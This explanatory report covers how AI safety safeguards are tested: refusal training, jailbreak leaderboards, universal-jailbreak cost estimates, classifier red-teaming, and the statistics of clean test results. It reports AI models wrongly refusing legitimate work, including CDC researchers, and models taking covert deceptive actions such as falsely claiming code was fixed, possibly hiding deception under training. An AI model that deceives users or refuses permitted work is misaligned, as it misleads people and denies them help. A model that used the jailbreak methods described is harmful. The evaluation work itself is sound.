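Suppose the developer collects the jailbreaks that defeated the old assistant, trains the new one to refuse them, and tests it on the same jailbreaks. The new assistant may have learned to recognise those particular messages without becoming more reluctant to write fraudulent letters, in which case the test will overstate the improvement.

The choice of attacks can make refusal training appear to work even if it did nothing. Imagine two equally vulnerable models, each of which fails against its own random 5 per cent of 1,000 attacks. If the tester keeps only the 50 attacks that defeated the first model, the success rate will appear to drop from 100 per cent against the first model to about 5 per cent against the second, or two or three attacks, although neither model is safer than the other.

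OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of Astra. It used AI attackers to write a fixed set of prompts that would defeat earlier models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are expected. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests also favour attacks that worked on older models, part of the difference comes from the choice of attacks.

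Held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of training, give a fairer estimate of how well refusal training works. Half the prompts in each of Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also held out the adaptive attackers it used for testing, and describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better against them than earlier models did. This is better evidence that the model learned something general than results on attacks used in training, but held-out attackers built by the same company may still resemble the training attackers.

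A fixed set of attacks, even a held-out one, also can't be adapted to the defence it tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, including some that train a model on existing attacks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. They also ran a public competition with over 500 participants. In their reported comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

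The result is hard to attribute to judge error because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have an interest in defences that work. However, the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could hold, not how much computing power it would take to break. An attacker with only a few hours might still give up, but a developer that tests only against such attackers should report that limit.

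### Wrongful refusals

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Refusal training can push a model in that direction, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. These requests need to resemble the forbidden ones, because even an overcautious model is likely to answer a request for a cake recipe.

Weidener and colleagues built such a test for biology. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts that described the same kind of protein-design task but differed in the protein's source. One prompt in each set concerned an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. They added 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed this check. On the main set, refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

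Ranking the models by refusal rate alone would have been misleading. Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's *J*, which here is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 95 per cent of risky requests and 90 per cent of harmless ones has a *J* of only 0.05, while one that refuses 80 per cent of risky requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.78. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* in the study, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65 per cent lower than earlier versions did, and was no better than they were at detecting the riskiest prompts.

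A high *J* is good only if the model should refuse the risky prompts, which is debatable here. The prompts came from the kind of work legitimate researchers do. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need help with a dangerous organism's protein. The developer has to decide which requests the model should refuse before using *J* to measure whether it refuses the right ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that avoids some of these disputes by starting with harms almost everyone condemns. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kind of harm, and gives refusals more weight. A buyer may find one number convenient, but a developer should look at both rates, because a cautious model and a more permissive one can get the same score. The index tests closed models through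 their developers' own services and open-weight models without extra filters. This reflects what a determined user could reach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

Some current models complete many unsafe tasks and also refuse many harmless ones. *BLINDSPOT* reports that, in tests on agents, Mistral Large 3 completed 58 per cent of unsafe tasks and refused 33 per cent of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4 per cent and refused 17 per cent. A new version of a model can also improve one rate while making the other worse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reported that Astra gave fewer unsafe answers than its predecessors and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

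The acceptable rate of wrongful refusals depends on how rare the harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Suppose the email assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are for fraudulent letters. More training raises the refusal rate on those from 95 to 99 per cent and the wrongful refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The extra training stops four more fraudulent letters a day and blocks about 4,000 more honest ones. Few developers would accept that many wrongful refusals to stop clumsy fraud, but many would if the four harmful requests concerned a pandemic virus.

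### Scores for models in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators can no longer learn much about the leading models from plain harmful requests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 per cent of such requests, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. The figure for Opus 4.5 that November was 99.78 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the test saturated and argued that refusals of harmless requests had become the real test. With failures at 0.22 per cent, a judge with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would be useless because its false alarms would far outnumber the real failures.

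Developers have responded with harder tests. OpenAI built one from real conversations that its existing models didn't yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model that fails on 10 per cent of such a set could fail in one in 100,000 of all conversations, or much more often.

Outside testers still get past refusal training. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. It keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 per cent on chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent on biological ones. Somebody who wants a chemical weapon would probably try more than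 once.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used an automated attacker that found serious failures within days, without a human expert. The study also found that resistance both rose and fell between versions of Claude, and that the changes differed across kinds of harm. If a model gets better at refusing fraud but worse at refusing cyberattacks, an overall score can hide the change, so a developer should report each kind of harm separately.

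Measuring low failure rates also requires larger tests than many researchers run. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), one of 43 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with no added defence. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from less than 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent. One added defence stopped that attack. Another stopped no more attacks and wrongly refused 11.5 per cent of legitimate actions. The paper rightly does not name a best defence, because 43 attacks are too few. A developer would need about 2,300 requests per version, with a separate sample for each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

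More test requests won't help if they are the wrong kind. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests, and refusal rates themselves, may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A user can start with innocent questions and gradually change the context. With the email assistant, he might ask for a friendly letter, then a more urgent one, and finally one that mentions a bank account.

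### Training a model not to deceive its users

Developers can use the same before-and-after design for other trained mitigations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a test of training against covert actions, which OpenAI carried out with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, such as by telling a user that it had fixed his code when it hadn't. The test involves no attacker, because the concern is that the model itself might misbehave.

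OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. The researchers then compared each trained model with the original in 26 evaluations comprising more than 180 simulated situations. Different researchers had built the evaluations, using different methods, so that they would not resemble the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, about a 30-fold drop in both.

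The evaluations used tasks held out from training, so the result is much stronger evidence than a retest on the training tasks would have been. But OpenAI reports that rare, serious failures remained. It also warns that such training might teach a model to hide its deception better, which would look the same from the outside as real improvement. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading the models' written reasoning, which works only while that reasoning is legible and honest. The training also made the models more aware of being tested, and that awareness can itself reduce covert actions.

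OpenAI then tested the training on conversations representative of real use, where it reduced deception only from 31.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent, a factor of about two. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, and that the two results aren't directly comparable because it measured deception differently. Still, anyone deciding whether to let such a model work unsupervised should give more weight to the second result, because those conversations are closer to what its users would ask.

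## Testing the complete set of safeguards against a determined attacker

A developer that tests refusal training with the filters switched off learns how well that one layer works. But an attacker using the released product has to get each request past every layer, from an account that the developer hasn't banned.

A developer has to attack the whole system to find out how hard it is to get past every layer. Testing the layers separately and multiplying the results won't show this, because the same attack may beat more than one layer. Suppose three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks. If they failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But a request disguised well enough to fool the filter may fool the model too. If the same tenth of attacks beat every layer, the second and third layers add nothing, and one attack in ten gets through. Real systems probably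 fall somewhere in between.

The drawback is that a tester may not learn which layer blocked a request. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, sent 360 undisguised dangerous requests to four leading models, ten times each. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's service blocked every request to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated any text, so the requests never tested Claude's refusal training. Google's service blocked nearly all the biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way but almost none of the others, leaving the model to refuse the rest.

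Monitoring is the hardest layer to include in a test. A filter acts on one message, but a ban may follow days of suspicious messages, so testers have to run realistic accounts for that long to see whether the developer notices. Bans can also come too late. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges, but only after the users had received answers. Experts who read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate.

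### Universal jailbreaks and effort

One dangerous answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, and each requires a new jailbreak that takes three hours to find. He would need 150 hours and would make many failed requests, which might get him banned. If he instead spends 20 hours finding a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, getting the 50 answers then takes little longer than asking 50 ordinary questions. He can also share the jailbreak with people who could never have found it themselves.

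Testers of complete systems therefore mostly look for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies distinguishes these from one-off cases in which a model says something toxic. He reports that the team broke every frontier model it tested, although attacks had become much harder.

If every system eventually fails, a pass-or-fail result is useless because it doesn't distinguish a product that testers can break in an afternoon from one that takes a team weeks. Testers therefore report how many hours or attempts they needed to find a successful attack, or how much money they spent. These figures can change even when the safeguards don't. A team that reuses tools from its last job will need fewer hours, and the same attack becomes cheaper if the developer cuts its prices.

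Attackers need much less help from an AI system to cause some harms. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress. Its investigators asked the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available in spring 2026 for a plan for either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Every product refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced a plan that the investigators considered viable. They didn't need a universal jailbreak. A developer worried about this kind of attack should also measure how long it takes to get a single complete plan.

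### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples from those rules, and trained the filters on them. The public tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how different one system can look under different measures.

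Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a jailbreak counted only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail. The result is less impressive because the prototype also refused many harmless requests, and a system that answers fewer questions gives an attacker fewer answers to exploit.

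Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power, as The Decoder reports.

The success rate fell by a factor of about 20, but 4.4 per cent of the 10,000 prompts, or 440, still succeeded, and none of the prompts could change in response to a refusal. Participants could adapt their prompts in the public demo that followed, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demo had eight levels, and 339 participants had over 300,000 interactions with the system. The safeguards held for five days, according to the security company NeuralTrust. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic classed as a universal jailbreak.

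Nobody could have predicted those five days from the 4.4 per cent figure. Hundreds of people were working in parallel and the quickest of them set the time, so the five days also can't be used to predict how long a lone attacker would take. One person might have needed months, or might have succeeded on the first day.

The later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), was meant to use little enough computation to be practical for everyday use. A light classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple detectors applied to the model's internal activity instead of its words. It needed a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic, well below the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 version had added to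 refusals.

Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on this version, and NeuralTrust puts the number of attempts at 198,000. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a good result, though the search was little more than half as long as the one in 2025. An attack that got full answers to seven of the questions would not have counted, even though those answers might give an attacker most of what he needs. Anyone who commissions such a test should ask for the best score any attack reached, as well as how many attacks met the criterion.

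### The UK institute's work

AISI has tested safeguards before and after release for most of the leading developers. Davies says his team worked with Anthropic on the classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that in each case his team and the developer found, reported and fixed a number of attacks together. He found that attacks became much harder but still succeeded against every model tested, which is a good summary of the field in 2025. His team carried out those attacks with cooperation from the developers that an ordinary criminal wouldn't have.

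Expert hours are a natural way to measure such a team's effort, but they become less useful once a program can do the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool mainly needs queries and computing power, so a developer that reports how many expert weeks its product withstood may be using the wrong measure. Building the tool still takes expert time.

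AISI has also published guidance for others who test safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, proposes five principles that form a step-by-step evaluation plan. In May 2025 the institute followed it with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards reduce a risk far enough. In a safety case, the developer has to connect the test result to the danger, because a safeguard that takes an expert twenty hours to break may be enough to stop a casual attacker but do little against a state laboratory.

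*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI's leaderboard is an attempt to compare safeguards between models.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Developers have usually compared their safeguards with those of their own previous model. In its 29 July announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI objects that buyers can't use this to compare safeguards across companies. It instead ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

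The test used 1,500 attacks built by combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. There were 72 requests for each of five types of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for specific technical information, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

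Running every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million queries, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. In each domain, an attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages counted as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 54 of all 72 requests, or 75 per cent.

FAR.AI counted 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with only plain requests would have missed most of this difference and made Gemini look as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. When FAR.AI repeated each undisguised request ten times, Grok complied with 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1 each, and Claude with none.

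It is unclear whether the 448 universal jailbreaks found on Grok are separate attacks. If they are, 30 per cent of the 1,500 attacks were universal in at least one domain. But FAR.AI scores each attack separately in each domain, and if the 448 are pairs of an attack and a domain, they make up 6 per cent of 7,500 pairs. Either way, the expert's attacks did much better than the randomly assembled ones. The 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, while the expert's 500 produced 385 and 231. The expert's attacks therefore produced universal jailbreaks at about 12 times the random rate on Grok and about 26 times on Gemini. One person designed all 500, so another expert might have done much better or worse.

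FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology on any model, including the two weak ones. This is probably because the companies guard biology more closely. In the tests with plain requests, Grok's and Gemini's services blocked more than 80 per cent of biology requests before the model answered. But the automated judge may also have contributed, since it missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology when checked against human labels. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score 48 on average, and would reach the required 54 only about one time in twelve. The biology result is therefore less certain than the safeguards' failures in other areas. The judge rarely marked a failed attack as a success, so its errors can't explain hundreds of successes.

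The same check included 200 answers from the two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second reading, the human reviewers found no real jailbreaks among these answers, so FAR.AI couldn't estimate how often its judge misses a successful jailbreak on models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak. It assumed the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and tries attacks one at a time in random order. The attacker tests each attack on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to check that it is reliable. The cost is roughly the price per query, times the number of queries per attack, times the number of attacks tried before one passes. FAR.AI adjusts the result for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one attack give an attacker fewer real options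 than ten different attacks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

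These estimates come from the appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard* and differ from the figures in FAR.AI's announcement, which gives $58 for Grok overall, $24 for Grok in cyber and under $300 for Gemini. The announcement calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, but in the table cyber is the most expensive to attack of the four domains where Grok failed. The announcement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain, but the table lists no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. Both sets of figures rank the models in the same order, so they are useful for comparing models, but SpaceXAI shouldn't use either to decide which domain to fix first.

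The prices also depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Grok's median cost across the five domains is $164 for the attacker described above and $925 for one who skips the quick screening. FAR.AI varied this and other assumptions and found that the ranking of the models never changed.

The figure of $14,200 is a lower bound because none of the attacks qualified. It reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, so it can't show which of the two strong models is stronger, or whether the next universal jailbreak would cost $15,000 or $15 million. The formula counts only the price of queries. It leaves out the work of building the tools and the cost of replacing banned accounts, so banning accounts quickly doesn't raise the estimate.

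FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because of how it chose the attacks. They all belong to known classes, and at least one developer already defends against each of them. A company whose model fails can therefore fairly be criticised for leaving out protection that its competitors have, however well the model resists other attacks. A pass means much less, because FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance and left out those that change in response to the model's replies. Running such a search for every attack and request would have cost too much. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied with that kind of attack, and AISI had announced its automated method five months before the leaderboard appeared.

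FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, and an attacker gains little from a wrong protocol. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites research suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on it for protection.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's tracker, by contrast, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and by November 2026 it covered 54 models on chemical and biological weapons. In addition to the chemical weapons figures given earlier, Gray Swan reported 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3 per cent on chemical weapons and 3.3 per cent on biological weapons. Gray Swan also found that the models' safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds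 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Many of the attacks that Gray Swan uses come from public competitions. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per cent of messages. By this measure, someone who succeeds on the last message of a ten-message conversation has a rate of 10 per cent. The average also combines very different attackers, since only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

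Ranking products by the chance that a single attack succeeds can give the opposite order from ranking them by the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose that on product A, one attack in 100 is a universal jailbreak and the other 99 never work. On product B, every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, but success on one request doesn't help with the next. Judged by break rate, A looks five times safer, at 1 per cent against 5 per cent, even though it is the only one of the two with a universal jailbreak.

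An attacker who needs 20 answers would make about 100 attempts on A to find the universal jailbreak, then 19 more to ask his remaining questions. On B, he would need about 20 attempts for each answer, or 400 in all, and would send more than three times as many messages that a monitor might notice. FAR.AI's method would find universal jailbreaks on A and none on B. Both rankings would be correct, and a buyer who looked at only one could choose the wrong product for his purpose.

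Tests of real models have shown a similar disagreement between two other measures. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several messages. The two tests ranked the models differently and revealed different failures. Comparing Gray Swan's scores with FAR.AI's cannot settle the matter, because FAR.AI tested models from the summer and the newest scores on the tracker are for their successors.

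The chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards is more useful when the concern is many people who each try once or twice. If a million people each made one harmful request, a success rate of 1.4 per cent would mean 14,000 harmful answers. For a small group with money and patience, the time and money needed to find a universal jailbreak are more relevant. A developer that expects both kinds of attacker should commission both tests and run them on the same version of the product.

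### Fixing what the testers find

A jailbreak is only useful to the developer if somebody reports it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he is partly describing his own difficulties. Before it published the leaderboard, FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its report and removed operational details from the public one. A company that hires testers can set the terms of disclosure in the contract, including who hears about a serious finding and how soon. It also needs a way for people it didn't hire to report what they find.

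The quickest fix after a successful attack is to block its exact wording, but that may not stop similar attacks. To fix the underlying weakness, the developer has to know which layers let the attack through. If the input filter missed a disguised request, the developer can train the filter on many similar disguises, and can also add a check that doesn't depend on the user's wording, such as a monitor on the model's reasoning. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers, so that one mistake isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

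The testers should then attack the repaired system again. They should try the original jailbreak and variations that the engineers who made the fix haven't seen. They also need time to search freely, because changing one filter can open a gap elsewhere. They should record the effort again. If the first universal jailbreak took 20 hours and the next takes 25, the developer has fixed one vulnerability and there are probably more. If a further 200 hours produce nothing, the repair may have dealt with a more general weakness.

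The retest should also include harmless requests. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A filter tightened hastily after an alarming report can easily cause this kind of interference, and the red team won't notice it unless someone has told them to check.

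Finally, the developer can turn the jailbreak into a template and add it to a fixed evaluation that runs on every new version. This helps catch old weaknesses that return, which can happen even when the model hasn't changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards changed from one day to the next, and cited this as evidence that developers were modifying the safeguards around the models. The developer should therefore run the fixed evaluation after every change to the filters and on a regular schedule in between, and should keep its contents private.

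## What a test that finds no failure shows

A developer that repairs a filter and attacks it again hopes for a null result, meaning that the test finds no failure. How reassuring that result should be depends partly on the number of attempts, which is easy to put into a formula. It also depends on whether the attempts resembled the uses or attacks that matter, whether the judge would have recognised a failure, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside the test.

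### The rule of three

Suppose a developer picks *n* uses of the email assistant at random and the assistant does no harm in any of them. Let *p* be the harm rate, the probability that one such use produces the harm. If the uses are independent, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the harm rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

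Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If people use the assistant 100 million times a day in the ways the developer tested, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day.

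Under the email assistant's test plan, the team repeats each successful attack on 300 new mailboxes, and the assistant may send replies if none of them leaks. By the same rule, 300 clean mailboxes are consistent with a leak rate of up to 1 per cent, so a scammer who emailed 100,000 users could still get the details of 1,000. To bring that down to 10, the team would need about 30,000 clean mailboxes for each attack.

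A judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it detects only two thirds of real failures, as FAR.AI's did in biology, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4.5/*n*, and the number of possible failures a day rises from 30,000 to 45,000. If the judge never detects a certain kind of harm, the test provides no bound on that harm, however many trials the developer runs.

### How far a clean result should move belief

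Someone deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how much a test that finds no failure should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The decision-maker's odds on the first hypothesis against the second after the test should be their odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

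Kaur compares a worrying harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. After *n* clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

A ratio of 1 means she has learned nothing from the test. With 520 clean trials, a worrying rate of 0.1 per cent and an acceptable rate of 0.05 per cent, Λ is 0.77. If she had thought the two rates equally likely, she should now put the chance of the worrying one at about 44 per cent, down from 50.

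Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were:

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

If the budget allows at most *N* trials, rearranging the formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can still shift the odds by that much. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a budget. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Scoring the same answers differently afterwards doesn't help, because it adds no information.

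Kaur derives *τ* from the harm that mistakes would cause. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds. A clean result then has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 trials if the worrying rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent.

Many people will want to compare a worrying rate with no harm at all rather than with half the rate. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no harm" is then 1/(1 − *p*)^*n*. The two middle columns of the table below are calculated from this formula rather than taken from Kaur, whose results are in the last column.

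| Worrying harm rate | How far 1,000 clean trials favour "no harm" | Clean trials needed to favour "no harm" by 20 to 1 | Clean trials needed to favour half the rate by 10 to 1 (Kaur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 to 1 | 300 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 to 1 | 3,000 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 to 1 | 30,000 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1.01 to 1 | 300,000 | 460,514 |

The same thousand trials without a failure are overwhelming evidence against a 1 per cent harm rate but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. The 20 to 1 column repeats the rule of three, because finding no failures is certain if the harm rate is zero and would happen one time in 20 at the worrying rate.

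Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 per cent, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much information as a single failure. This is correct, but as Kaur acknowledges, both results favour the acceptable rate, because about five failures would be expected at the worrying rate and between two and three at the acceptable one. The comparison is no reason to set aside a failure when even one would be a catastrophe.

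The paper is a preprint, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary. Its conclusions assume that trials are independent and that the budget is limited to 100,000 trials. A large developer may be able to run more when a program can judge whether the harm occurred, but ten times as many trials would reduce the lowest rate of harm that testing can detect only tenfold.

### Eight published test suites

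Kaur applied the formulas to eight published test suites without running any models. The calculation used assumed harm rates and distinguished the suites only by their number of items. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would almost never pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model with a rate of 0.1 per cent would pass them all 59 per cent of the time, and would pass all 313 prompts in another set, StrongREJECT, 73 per cent of the time.

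Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes more data. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A test using AdvBench would detect the fall 23 per cent of the time, and one using SafetyBench, the largest suite with 2,100 items, would detect it 59 per cent of the time.

The suites don't all measure the same thing. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often. A perfect score on either provides no bound on how often a model gives harmful help. Kaur included them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about release.

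The number of prompts can also overstate the amount of evidence. Test suites often contain many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation when failures are rare.

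Collecting several answers to each prompt can also make results hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response in four cases out of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt. Readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, though that number is closer to what a user would want to know.

Even many independent prompts don't help if they are unlike the ones people send. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is a good reason not to use a clean result on these suites to predict failures in ordinary use. The comparison used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show whether the prompts resemble those of real attackers. Kaur knew of no large public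 collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### What adaptive search adds

A red team can find a failure that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Suppose the email assistant leaks bank details only when an email hides instructions in a fake calendar invitation, and only one email in five million does this. A random sample of 10,000 emails has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. A tester who suspects calendar invitations can write a hundred such emails and find the leak in an afternoon.

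If 30 of the hundred succeed, the failure rate in the test is 30 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use is 30 per cent of one in five million, or about six leaks in 100 million emails, provided the tester's invitations are typical of those users receive. The rate in ordinary use would rise quickly if scammers heard about the trick.

OpenAI has begun to use AI agents as adversarial auditors. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and try again. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина) notes that the auditors' findings depend on their access and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

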